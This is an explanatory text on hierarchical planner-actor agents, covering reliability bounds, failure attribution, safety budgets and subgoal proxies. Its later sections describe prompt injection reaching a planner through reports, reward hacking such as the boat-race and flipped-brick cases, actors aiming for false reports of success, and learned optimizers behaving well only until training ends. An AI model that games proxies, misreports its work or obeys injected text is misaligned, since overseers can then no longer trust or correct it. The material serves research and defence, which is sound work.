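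Even without this problem, 300 runs are few. If each of five subsystems succeeds in 297 of its 300 runs, the lower bounds that hold for all five at once with 95% confidence are only about 0.967 each. This gives a bound of 0.845 for the chain, compared with 0.951 from the observed success rates. Certifying 0.99 for each subsystem at the same joint confidence takes 459 runs per subsystem with no failures. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes formal from probabilistic guarantees. The theorem is formal, but the numbers that Neary and colleagues put into it are estimates, so the result for a particular robot is probabilistic at best. Testing the whole chain directly would avoid multiplying the uncertainties, but the tests would have to be repeated whenever the order of the rooms changed.

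The framework also assumes a reliable signal that a subsystem has reached an exit state. If a detector wrongly reports success in 2% of runs that would otherwise have succeeded, the success probability of each link falls from about 0.99 to 0.97, and that of the whole chain falls to 0.86.

Finally, the environment must stay as it was during testing. The prediction for the fourth labyrinth holds only if every room behaves as it did in the others. When part of the environment changes, *VeRecycle* (2025) takes policies that each have a certified lower bound on their probability of success, works out what bound still holds for each, and multiplies these new bounds along a route. The planner can then favour the least affected policies, and engineers don't have to certify everything again.

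### Where planner-actor agents fail

Nobody has certified bounds of this kind for language-model agents, but several experiments measure which part of the system fails. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave small models human-written plans for 104 tasks on live websites. GPT-5-nano, the best of the three models they tested, completed every subgoal in 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. The plans averaged about three subgoals, so each subgoal succeeded about 73% of the time if failures were independent. About a third of the model's actions changed nothing on the page. These figures are approximate because a language model judged whether each subgoal was complete, and it agreed with the researchers in 41 of the 50 cases they checked.

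With a stronger planner, the actor causes an even larger share of the remaining failures. *LogLook* (2026) used a frontier model as planner on RoboMME, the robot-arm benchmark that requires memory. With correct subgoals from the simulator, the actor succeeded in 658 of 800 episodes. With the model's subgoals, it succeeded in 59 episodes that it had failed with the correct ones and failed in 62 where it had succeeded, for a total of 655. A better planner could hardly have raised the score, and the remaining failures were mostly on movements that the actor does badly.

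Planning can still be the weak point. Tan and colleagues found that plans from an untrained model made all five actors worse at household tasks like those in the training set, and three of the five worse at unfamiliar ones. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models on ten simulated kitchen tasks where the robot has to find something out first, such as which mug has a certain label underneath. The best model succeeded in 24% of 500 episodes. Execution caused only 19–23% of failures, while missing evidence and wrong decisions caused 64–72%. The models often stopped exploring and committed to an answer too early. When Liu and colleagues supplied the hidden information and tested the movements separately, the models could perform most of them. Each model commanded the arm and the base itself, without a separate actor, so the percentages compare kinds of error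 rather than components. The tasks were also built to hide information, whereas the website tasks mostly tested whether a small model could find the right button.

Some failures arise from the interaction between the planner and the actor. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared planners' and actors' reports about the same scene in grid puzzles. In 85.0% of failed runs, the reports disagreed at least once. In 31.1%, the actor departed from its subgoal, and in 8.4%, one of the models was not capable enough. Disagreement was common in general, which makes the 85.0% figure less striking. Two copies of Claude Opus 5 disagreed at 26.5% of handovers, and at that rate, five independent handovers would include at least one disagreement 79% of the time.

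The interventions provide more convincing evidence. When a subgoal was impossible, a GPT-5.6 actor correctly handed control back to the planner in only 0.4% of cases. When a stronger model supplied the relevant facts about the scene, it did so in 94.5%, while randomly chosen facts made no difference. Giving correct facts to both roles raised the success rate of one pair of GPT-5.6 models from 47.2% to 84.1%. That gain may come from better information as much as from agreement. But success on one set of puzzles also rose from 38.6% to 54.4% when the pair received no outside information but was told where its reports conflicted and could discuss the conflicts. He and colleagues' model can't represent this failure, because it assumes that the Actor observes the true state.

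### How far replanning helps

A planner that revises its plan only when the actor reports trouble would rarely do so with the actor that almost never handed back an impossible subgoal. The value of $r$ in the retry formula therefore depends as much on detecting trouble as on finding a better plan.

In the most favourable case, where the robot can see and correct each fault, replanning recovers from all of them. *AEROS* (2026) tested this case by comparing a fixed plan with replanning after every step, over 100 trials each, with a 30% rate of injected alignment failures. The fixed plan succeeded in 70% of trials, which is what one would expect if every injected fault ruined it. Replanning succeeded in all trials, with an average of 0.7 extra steps.

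Failures that are less artificial are harder to recover from. In *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025), a monitor switched the robot to its next-best plan whenever uncertainty was high. On an unfamiliar drawer-packing task, this raised success from 67.5% to 74.0%, eliminating a fifth of the failures. People had to calibrate the monitor by hand for each task.

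Aghzal and colleagues allowed one round of replanning on websites. This substantially improved GPT-5-nano's results but barely helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the weakest execution. The new plans resembled the human-written ones less than the original plans did, yet the actor completed more of their subgoals. After some exploration, a planner can account for what the site allows and what the actor can do, which a person writing a plan in advance doesn't know.

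Planners can also learn to recover. *From Failures to Supervision* (2026) trained a planner on failures and tested it with deliberate disturbances. Success on short tasks rose from 53.8% to 76.9%. On the four tasks with six to nine steps, the number of successes rose from zero to three, but four tasks are too few to show how recovery depends on task length.

Frequent feedback may matter more than an elaborate plan. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2026) compared three planners on long household tasks. ReAct, in which a language model chooses one step at a time after seeing the last result, succeeded in 45% of tasks, compared with 32% for a symbolic planner and 33% for a planner with explicit beliefs. The three systems differ in many ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of replanning alone. All three made more attempts than people needed for the same tasks.

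### Assigning a failure to one level

If a planner tells the actor to put a tall pot on a low shelf and the actor drops it, the log records a failed placement even though the mistake was in the plan. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts analysed 220 failed runs of three language-model agents. They attributed roughly half or more of the failures to components that act on the outside world, for example by browsing or editing code, and 18–29% to planners.

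These shares depend on Chen and colleagues' choice to blame the earliest step after which the task could no longer succeed. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they blame that component. Adding a checker can therefore reduce the failures attributed to the planner even if the planner makes as many mistakes as before.

Automatic attribution is much less reliable. With complete records, including the inputs to each component, a language-model agent identified the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Rerunning parts of the task to test its guesses raised step accuracy only to 33.3%. In Magentic-One, a system with a central planner, the agent identified 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third, where most of them occurred. Early planning mistakes often have no visible effect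 until much later, so a developer who relies on such a tool will tend to repair the actor when the planner is at fault.

Several methods use more specific evidence. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) examines loops in which the agent keeps failing. It attributes the failure to the planner if the planner repeats essentially the same command despite error messages, and to the actor if the planner makes sensible changes but the failures continue. *DeFA* (2026) checks whether a correct step was possible at a given point and would have turned the failure into a success. This is the right criterion, but a language model applies it by reading the record, without running the alternative.

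Replacing one component and running the task again gives stronger evidence. If correct subgoals barely improve the result, as in *LogLook*, the planner isn't what limits performance. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) scores plans separately, so a high planning score with poor results points to the actor. Such tests can miss problems that the two levels share. Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time, 45% with a perfect planner, 45% with a perfect actor and 95% with both. Either test alone would suggest that the component it replaced hardly matters. The levels also affect each other during a run. In *WorldGuide* (2026), which generates step-by-step videos of tasks such as cooking, adding a memory raised plan accuracy by 7.49% without any change to the planner or the component that carries out its steps, because poor execution had been giving the planner misleading scenes.

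### When the planner hides a fault in the actor

A planner that learns from reward can mask faults in the actor. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a high-level policy may learn to compensate for low-level bugs, and recommends testing low-level skills separately.

In the earlier example, the actor always stops 20% short of its target, so the planner learns to order 1.25 metres for a 1-metre move. The robot arrives in the right place, and the usual success rates don't reveal a problem. If an engineer then repairs the actor, the robot overshoots by 0.25 metres on each move. After five such moves it is 1.25 metres too far along, and the repair looks like the cause of the failure. The same thing happens if someone combines the planner with a different actor. Even before the repair, a person reading the subgoals would misjudge where the robot was about to go.

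Neary and colleagues' algorithm also works around weak subsystems, since it took the longer route once the lava-room subsystem reached only 0.88. But it tests each subsystem against its own exit conditions and records the shortfall, so an engineer can see what needs repair. A planner trained only on the reward for the whole task keeps no such record. To find the fault in the actor that stops short, someone has to bypass the planner, command a one-metre move and measure how far the robot goes.

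## Safety constraints on plans and on actions

A safety constraint limits what may happen during a task, whether or not the task succeeds. A robot that overshoots its target by 0.25 metres may miss the shelf, but it may also hit someone. Success rates don't measure this danger, because a robot can put the teapot on the shelf every time and still scald someone on the way.

Safety at one level doesn't guarantee safety at the other. Suppose the planner tells the actor to carry a pot of hot tea to a shelf. The shelf is a safe place for the pot, so a planner that checks only destinations will approve the subgoal, even though the shortest path passes over a child's head.

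Harmless subgoals can also become dangerous in the wrong order. In an example from *SafeMind* (2025), a study of language-model agents that control robots, the robot should fill a pot with water before it turns on the stove. If it reverses these steps, it heats an empty pot, even though it carries out each step correctly.

In other cases, no order of the steps is safe. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot agents on tasks such as putting a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach. The result is dangerous even if the arm moves slowly and touches only the bottle, so a more skilful actor makes harm more likely.

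### Three kinds of limit

To state a constraint, the designer gives each step a *cost* $c_t$, separate from the reward. Suppose the cost is 1 for every step spent in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The designer can then limit the expected total cost, limit the probability of ever being unsafe, or forbid unsafe states altogether:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t c_t\Bigr] \le d, \qquad \Pr(c_t = 1 \text{ for some } t) \le \delta, \qquad c_t = 0 \text{ at every step of every possible path.}$$

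An MDP with a limit on expected cost is called a *constrained MDP*. Most of the learning methods below use this kind of limit, although it can allow a lot of unsafe behavior. With $d = 25$, a robot may spend 250 steps in an unsafe state in one episode out of ten, or 25 steps in every episode.

A very low limit is more informative because the probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A limit of $d = 0.01$ therefore also keeps that probability at or below 1%. Discounting weakens this guarantee. If $\gamma = 0.99$, an unsafe step 100 steps from now counts as only 0.37 of a step, so the same limit allows it with a probability of up to 2.7%.

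An actor that drops the pot in 15.6% of its grasps can't obey the rule "never drop the pot". Absolute rules are more practical for things the agent controls, such as when it turns on the stove. *SafeMind* divides such rules into *factual*, *causal* and *temporal* ones. Factual rules must hold at every step, causal rules require one action to come before another, and temporal rules require an action within a certain time.

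### Dividing a budget between the levels

Expected costs add up even when failures share a cause, so a planner with five subgoals and a total limit of 0.01 can allow each subgoal 0.002. The same division works for probability limits, because the probability of a failure in at least one subgoal is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. Equal shares are wasteful, though, since moving an empty gripper needs a much smaller share than carrying hot tea.

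To divide a budget well, the planner needs to know how a tighter limit would affect each subgoal. In *Bi-Level Online Provisioning and Scheduling with Switching Costs and Cross-Level Constraints* (2026), the upper level sets a budget and the lower level returns a *multiplier*, which measures how much its performance would improve with a slightly larger budget. If an extra 0.001 of budget would add 0.5 to the reward while carrying the pot but only 0.1 while pouring, the planner should move some of the budget from pouring to carrying. The method also needs a policy already known to be safe, which the agent uses until it has enough data.

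In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025), the upper level sets the fraction of the budget to spend, and the lower level can choose only repairs that together fit within that amount. Spending therefore never exceeds the limit, whereas methods that only penalize overspending allow some of it. A robot's risk can be limited in the same way only if the risk of each movement is known in advance.

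A hazard can go unchecked when each level is designed on the assumption that the other will handle it. For example, the planner might check only that the shelf is clear, and the actor might only limit its speed. Both checks can pass even if the path takes the robot past a child with hot tea, because neither level checks the path. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, warn that checks on the meaning of an instruction can miss physical dangers. If the levels are poorly coordinated, an error in locating the robot can lead to a collision that no high-level check detects.

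Budgets can fail in the same way if the planner and the actor each treat a limit of 0.01 as their own, because they may then use 0.02 between them. *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (2025) avoids this by having both levels count the same safety cost, so both estimate one shared total.

### Safe subgoals and imagined movements

Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, give each level its own safety term. Their method, ITES, trains a *cost model* $C(g, s)$ to estimate the probability that a nearby subgoal $g$ is a safe place to be. The planner chooses a new subgoal every 10 or 20 steps and learns to minimize

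$$L^{\text{planner}} = -Q(s,g) + \beta_1 L_{\text{adj}}(s,g) - \beta_2\, C(g,s) + \lambda\, Q_c(s,g).$$

Here $Q$ is the expected task reward, and $L_{\text{adj}}$ penalizes subgoals too far away to reach in time. $Q_c$ is the expected cost over the rest of the episode. Its multiplier $\lambda$ rises while $Q_c$ is above the limit $d$ and falls while $Q_c$ is below it.

With the cost model alone, the planner learned to choose subgoals that were safe in themselves but lay behind obstacles, so the actor could reach them only by a long detour. $Q_c$ discourages such choices because it is trained on the costs that the robot incurs on the way to each subgoal.

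The actor learns to avoid danger on the way with the help of a *world model*, a set of neural networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. During training, the method picks a random number of steps $n$, uses the world model to imagine the actor's next $n$ steps, and applies the cost model to the state where they end. The actor's loss is

$$L^{\text{actor}} = -Q(s,a,g) - \beta_3\, C(\hat{s}_n, s),$$

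where $\hat{s}_n$ is the imagined state. Because $n$ is random, training covers the whole path on average. Adding up the costs of every imagined state worked less well, partly because prediction errors accumulate. The actor's loss contains no limit $d$, so only the planner adjusts to the budget.

Gorbov and colleagues tested ITES on a simulated four-legged robot in two mazes and on a robot arm that pushes an object to a target. A step had a cost of 1 if the four-legged robot was too close to a wall or the object was in a forbidden area. The table compares ITES with two methods that have no planner: SafeDreamer, which also uses a world model, and TD3LAG, which adds a multiplier to a standard learning algorithm.

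| Task | Cost limit | ITES: success, cost | SafeDreamer: success, cost | TD3LAG: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88%, 15.2 | 0%, 13.0 | 13%, 133.5 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35%, 183 | 0%, 216.3 | 0%, 128.7 |
| Pushing | 25 | 42%, 12.8 | 0%, 6.7 | 5%, 54.7 |

The average cost of ITES ended below the limit in all three tasks. Some flat methods had lower costs in the mazes, but mainly because their robots stood still. Hierarchical learners without the two safety models reached the goal in the C-shaped maze about as often as ITES, so the high success rate there came mostly from the hierarchy. The safety models reduced the cost, by 42% according to Gorbov and colleagues.

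These results don't show that every run stayed within the limit. In the C-shaped maze, the cost was 15.2 ± 17.3. If 17.3 is a standard deviation, some runs or episodes must have exceeded 25, because costs between 0 and 25 that average 15.2 can't have a standard deviation above 14. The limits are also loose. A cost of 183 in the W-shaped maze means the robot spent 183 of at most 500 steps too close to a wall.

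The averages describe the robot after training. ITES begins with 30,000 random steps, after which its cost model identifies only 20–30% of the dangerous states in the C-shaped maze. It needs about 500,000 steps to become competent. Like the exploration required by He and colleagues' regret proof, these early steps can do harm before the agent has learned what to avoid. The maze robot doesn't observe the walls, so its cost model has to learn where they are and would have to start again in a different maze.

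Gorbov and colleagues also removed the safety terms one at a time. The planner's term produced much of the reduction in cost. Without the actor's term, costs varied more because the robot sometimes entered dangerous areas on its way to safe subgoals. An actor with imagined safety but no planner had much higher costs because it could look only 10 steps ahead.

### Carrying a budget under uncertainty

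A robot that doesn't know where it is can't know whether it is about to break a limit. Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning*, plan with a belief about the state and pass the remaining budget from option to option. After each step, their method subtracts the cost expected under the current belief and corrects for discounting:

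$$d \leftarrow \frac{d - c(b,a)}{\gamma}.$$

If the limit is 0.1 and the first option uses 0.03, the next option starts with 0.07 before the correction. If the first option lasts 10 steps, its whole 0.03 falls on the first step, and $\gamma = 0.95$, the correction raises 0.07 to $0.07 / 0.95^{10} \approx 0.117$. The robot can then take a greater risk than it could at the start, because the discounted limit gives less weight to later harm.

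In one test problem, a robot on a line starts at about position 2, with a standard deviation of 2. It has to stop near 0 but can measure its position well only near 10. Each step it spends beyond 12 has a cost of 1, and the limit on the expected cost is 0.1. A single move of 10 would break this limit immediately, because it has a 50% chance of putting the robot beyond 12. A move of 5 has only a 0.6% chance of putting it there.

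The planner searches over options such as "find your position safely" and "go to the goal", and simulates each to its end, which makes the search much smaller than one over single moves. On the line problem, the method earned an average of 68.6 with a cost of 0.027, while the better of two flat planners earned 5.9. In two problems where a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't know its starting position, the method averaged 5.7 and 5.2, while both flat planners had negative averages. The method kept the average cost below the limit in all four test problems.

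The paper also proves that the whole plan stays within its limit if every option is "locally feasible" for the budget it receives, which Jamgochian and colleagues informally describe as keeping to that budget while the option is in control. The plan can still exceed its limit if an option keeps to its budget only on average. Suppose the limit is 0.1, and carrying the pot costs 0.2 if the robot finds the floor wet, which happens half the time, and nothing otherwise. The expected cost is 0.1, which is allowed. But if the floor is dry, the whole budget remains, and the next option may use it. Ignoring discounting, the expected total is then $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15$, which is over the limit.

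The formal definition avoids this problem by including the expected cost of everything that follows the option. The guarantee then follows almost directly, since the first option already has to account for the rest of the plan. It is harder to build options that meet the condition from every belief the robot might reach, and Jamgochian and colleagues wrote theirs by hand.

When all the options were feasible, the method stayed within the limit with very little search, while a flat planner needed much more search to do so. Without feasible options, the search tends towards safe plans only as it gets longer. A monitor can interrupt an option that is about to break the limit, but by then the robot may have no safe option left.

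### Checks at each stage of a language-model agent

Language-model agents rarely have a numerical budget. *SafeMind* looks for broken rules at four stages: understanding the instruction, perceiving the scene, planning, and turning the plan into actions. Its benchmark has 5,558 instruction-image pairs in four groups. The first group contains instructions that are dangerous in themselves, and the second contains instructions that are dangerous only in the scene shown, such as turning on a microwave with a cat inside. The third requires the agent to find a safe order for several steps, and the fourth requires it to follow a safety requirement stated in the instruction.

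The paper's own agent, SafeMindAgent, adds three checks to a planner and an executor (the paper's term for the actor). Before planning, the agent retrieves safety rules relevant to the instruction. It then compares the draft plan with the scene to retrieve more rules, and finally it checks the list of actions. If the last check fails, either the planner revises the plan or the executor tries again with the same plan, depending on which one the verdict identifies.

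For example, one instruction requires the robot to pour oil into the pan no more than two steps after switching on the stove. The planner is at fault if the plan has the robot fetch the oil after switching on the stove, and the executor is at fault if the plan has the robot fetch the oil first but the executor adds unnecessary movements before pouring. Identifying which one failed matters because retrying a bad plan won't fix it.

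With GPT-4o as the underlying model, SafeMindAgent broke no safety rule in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.4% for the safest of five other agents. Its success rate of 93.8% roughly matched the highest of theirs. The next table shows how the safety rate rose as the checks were added.

| Checks | Dangerous instruction | Dangerous scene | Order of steps | Stated requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 37.2% | 54.5% | 77.6% |
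| Instruction | 42.4% | 56.1% | 72.6% | 77.8% |
| Instruction and plan | 56.9% | 72.6% | 76.4% | 78.5% |
| Instruction, plan and actions | 58.1% | 72.8% | 78.5% | 92.5% |

The check on actions made a large difference only for stated requirements, many of which involve timing. A planner may treat "pour the oil" as one step, while the executor needs several to pick up the bottle, move it and tilt it. Even with all three checks, the agent followed 84.0% of temporal rules, compared with 95.6% of factual rules and 98.0% of causal rules. An agent that breaks tasks down over three levels followed only 20.4% of the temporal rules.

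SafeMindAgent had an advantage over the other agents because its 300 safety rules came from tasks in the same benchmark. The tests didn't reuse those tasks, but the rules' coverage still affected safety. The safety rate for dangerous instructions was 56.2% with a mixed set of rules and 32.4% when all the rules came from ordering tasks. The results also don't show how often the verdict is right about the level, and Chen, Wang and colleagues found automatic attribution of failures unreliable. A language model judged safety from written lists of actions, so it would miss a dangerous path between two safe positions.

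### Recognizing a hazard and avoiding it

Chang and colleagues let current models control a simulated robot arm and used the simulator's state to decide whether harm occurred. None of their 91 hazardous tasks can be completed safely, so the right response is to refuse. They also asked each model, without giving it control, whether carrying out the instruction would be risky. The table shows five of the twelve models. In the remaining episodes, the model neither refused for safety reasons nor caused harm.

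| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |

Across all twelve models, 37.4% of episodes ended in harm. In about half of these, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard while it was acting. In another 16.3%, it recognized a danger and tried to work around it. For instance, GPT-6 Astra planned to close a microwave door without hitting a cat in its path, but hit the cat. Claude Fable 5.2 took care not to touch a baby when it put medicine next to the baby, but this did nothing to prevent poisoning. Tasks with a risk of poisoning had the highest rate of harm, at 61.1% of episodes.

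Chang and colleagues also tested vision-language-action models, which almost never refused. Their harm rates were often low, but only because they failed at the tasks. Training one of them, $\pi_{0.5}$, on similar tasks without hazards raised its harm rate from 19.0% to 34.6%. Improving an actor can therefore make the whole system more dangerous if nothing above it refuses harmful instructions.

Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings lowered the harm rate from 37.4% to 30.4%. A separate check doesn't rely on the planner to account for the danger. *EMBGuard* (2026) trains a small model to check each proposed action and send the planner an explanation of any hazard. *HomeGuard* (2026) marks the hazard's position in the image and passes that position to the level that controls movement, which can then plan a path around the hazard. This would suit tasks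 where the robot can work safely near a cat, but the robot should still refuse the medicine task. *CAPSafe* (2026) found that examples of safe plans consistently raised the rate of safely completed tasks, while abstract safety guidelines helped only proprietary models.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted data

In the examples so far, the reports to the planner were at worst mistaken. Agents that read emails and web pages also face *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in the text the agent reads. In a hierarchy, this text can reach the planner as part of a report and change its next subgoal.

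One defence against prompt injection is to choose all the actions before reading anything untrusted. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this "plan-then-execute". If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. Text hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third action or change the recipient. It can still change what the email says, so a fixed plan protects the choice of actions but not their content.

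A planner that fixes its whole plan in advance can't use what it learns along the way. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of software repair, where each patch affects what the next error will be, so nobody can write the full plan in advance. Similarly, if a household robot plans before looking inside the microwave, its plan can't account for a cat in there.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, measured part of this trade-off in text-based search tasks. Some agents planned all the way to the goal by guessing what they hadn't observed, and others planned only as far as their observations allowed. Success rates were similar. In a coin-finding task, when the agent had accurate statistics about the room layout, long plans needed about 40% fewer model calls but led to more failed actions. Without the statistics, they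 saved few calls and failed far more often. Huang and colleagues recommend short plans when mistakes are serious or irreversible. Even their long-planning agents could replan after a failure, which a strictly fixed plan doesn't allow.

One compromise lets the planner receive feedback only in a form that can't carry instructions. In *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026), an agent that fails at a subtask picks a reason from a fixed list. The planner then repairs the plan using a fixed set of changes, and the new plan must satisfy the same policies as the old one. If the list had 16 reasons, three reports could influence the planner in at most $16^3 = 4{,}096$ ways, whereas free text has no such practical limit.

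On tasks that require replanning, this system completed 64.3% and 65.7% with two GPT-5.6 models. A system that can change the plan only within a policy set at the start completed 54.3% and 34.3%. The restricted reports leave out details, which slightly reduced performance on some tasks. They also don't help when an agent falsely reports success, since the planner then has no reason to replan. Most of the attacks that still worked used such unverified results. When Mallick and colleagues added a language model to check each result, the share of blocked attacks rose from about 87% to 96.8%.

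Other designs set an explicit limit on outside influence. *Trident* (2026) sets a budget for how much the planner may learn from untrusted data. The budget bounds the number of different courses of action an attacker could cause, and with a budget of zero the attacker can't change the agent's actions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that an agent is protected against a defined class of attacks if, when it first reads untrusted data, it permanently loses access to every tool that injected text could misuse. The proof doesn't cover tools whose replies depend on the request, such as search engines.

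If a robot's actor is restricted in what it can send to the planner, the most useful message to keep may be "stop". An actor that can halt when it sees a cat doesn't need to send the planner any free text. An attacker who triggered the stop signal could block the task but not choose a different one.

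## Subgoals as imperfect statements of the task

Completing a subgoal can undermine the task it was meant to serve, even when nobody attacks the agent. Suppose a planner's task is to put a teapot on a shelf that holds four cups, so it gives the actor the subgoal of clearing the shelf. If the actor's reward depends only on whether the shelf is empty, the actor can earn the full reward by sweeping the cups onto the floor.

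Demski and Garrabrant (2018), in *Subsystem Alignment*, describe the general problem as building one agent out of parts that don't work against each other. In their example, an agent that builds houses delegates building the stairs to one of its parts. That part should pursue its goal only as part of building a house. But if it had the whole goal of building a house, the agent would contain a second house builder, and delegating would not have simplified the task.

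A subgoal therefore leaves out some of the task, which makes it a *proxy*, an imperfect stand-in for the planner's objective. A capable actor finds the best way to satisfy the proxy, and this way can be bad for the task.

### How the actor's ability changes the outcome

Suppose a shelf holds four cups, and the planner gains 1 if the shelf is emptied and loses 1 for each broken cup. The actor can move the cups to a cupboard, which breaks none of them even if the attempt fails, or try to sweep them off, which breaks all four. The actor picks whichever option is more likely to earn its own reward.

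| Actor | Chance that moving clears the shelf | Chance that sweeping clears it | Choice | Expected value to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 20% | Move | 0.7 |
| Strong | 95% | 99.9% | Sweep | −3.0 |
| Strong, rewarded for the whole task | 95% | 99.9% | Move | 0.95 |

The strong actor is better at both methods, yet the planner gets a worse result with it. A weak actor is not reliably safer, though, because it would also sweep if it could move the cups only 10% of the time.

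More often, a weak actor misses the subgoal. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a robot model that writes a plan before it moves. On familiar tasks its written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. In one example the plan was to pick up the soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese.

The argument also depends on how the strong actor learned. An actor that searches for the most reward will find the sweep, but one that imitates people will probably move the cups, because people do.

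Telling the actor about the whole task does not change what it is rewarded for. An actor rewarded only for an empty shelf still sweeps the cups off, even if it knows they are for tea. Rewarding it for the whole task, as HiPER does, removes the conflict, but then the subgoal need not describe what the actor is doing. More knowledge can even make things worse, because an actor that knows how the planner checks its work can aim for a false report of success. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent can tell a part to do something rather than to convince the rest of the agent that it has done it. They conclude that an agent shouldn't rely on being able to outsmart its own parts.

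### Limits on the argument

Rohin Shah points out in a comment on the essay that a part can work toward its subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only "normal" strategies. For example, someone writing a blog post tries to write a good one but doesn't recheck every word. An option's stopping rule already limits its time, but the part could still sweep the cups off the shelf in a second. Restricting it to familiar ways of clearing shelves would prevent that.

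Another commenter, nostalgebraist, argues that limiting a component's output can make it safe however capable it is. On this view, not much can go wrong if the component can only choose which items to show a user. This is reassuring for a component that only suggests routes to a robot, but less so for one that controls the robot's arm.

Demski and Garrabrant think that subgoals an AI sets explicitly might not be very hard to get right. They worry more about parts produced by a search, such as training, because the search keeps whatever scores well and nobody has specified the goals of those parts. Garrabrant adds in the comments that it is fairly unrealistic to expect a part to stably optimize exactly what its programmers specified, and that a system is much more likely to go off in some random direction.

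### Telling the failures apart

If the planner orders the actor to clear the wrong shelf, the subgoal is mistaken, and even a person who carried it out carefully would not help. If the actor breaks the cups while clearing the correct shelf, the subgoal was reasonable but the actor pursued it too hard. A third possibility is that the actor learned a separate aim of collecting cups, because collecting cups and clearing shelves always went together in training.

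Changing one thing at a time can distinguish these cases. Correcting the order fixes a mistaken subgoal, and penalizing broken cups stops the sweeping. But an actor that has learned to collect cups may still collect them when ordered to wipe the table.

Among imperfect subgoals, mistaken ones have the best experimental support. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which coding agents tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. Agents fixed fewer bugs without a plan than with the standard one, and they conclude that an incomplete plan was more harmful than no plan. Part of the harm was indirect, because DeepSeek-R1 often started producing malformed commands when a step was missing.

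In some runs, the standard plan led to a bad subgoal. The agent wrote an incorrect test, then repeatedly wrote patches that failed it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug. This happened consistently in only 31 combinations of model and bug, and the models may have memorized some of the fixes from their training data.

The evidence for subgoals pursued too hard comes mainly from agents without a planner. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recount two well-known cases in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, both involving a proxy written by a person. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Another agent was supposed to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom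 face. It learned to flip the red brick over instead.

Dietterich's robot, which keeps going back through a door, shows that a hierarchy can fail in the same way. A direct test would keep the planner's subgoals fixed while making the actor steadily more capable, but no such experiment on planner-actor agents seems to exist. The closest result is Chang and colleagues' finding that further training made a robot model more harmful. However, the instructions in that study were themselves harmful, so the actor did not have to exploit a gap in them.

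The experiments on learned aims also involve single agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an agent that learned to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. In a world with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys as if they were valuable in themselves. Another agent learned to pick up shields against monsters and kept doing so in a world without monsters.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use the term *mesa-optimization* for when a learned model is itself an optimizer, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The key collector need not be an optimizer, since a simple habit of walking towards keys would produce the same behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a mesa-optimizer that understood its training might behave well only until training ended. No experiment appears to have found an actor behaving this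 way towards its planner.

### The case for plans in language

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents built around language models largely avoid these problems. Such an agent stores its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences, and a program passes the relevant ones to the model for each decision. The designer can write "try to win the race" instead of inventing a score for targets. A language model already encodes the facts that circling in a lagoon doesn't win races and that spare keys are useless without chests. A person or a second model can also read the plan and stop it.

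To illustrate the possible benefit, they start from an earlier estimate of about a 10% chance that advanced AI leads to an existential catastrophe through loss of human control. Their adjustments, which are judgements rather than measurements, lower the figure to 1.9% or 0.05%, depending on how much they assume language agents reduce each risk.

Klissarov and colleagues argue for hierarchies in general on the more modest grounds that people can read and correct subgoals such as "descend to the first floor". They note that not all hierarchical methods produce readable behaviour, and that abstraction can hide important details. For example, "descend to the first floor" omits whether a child is sitting on the stairs.

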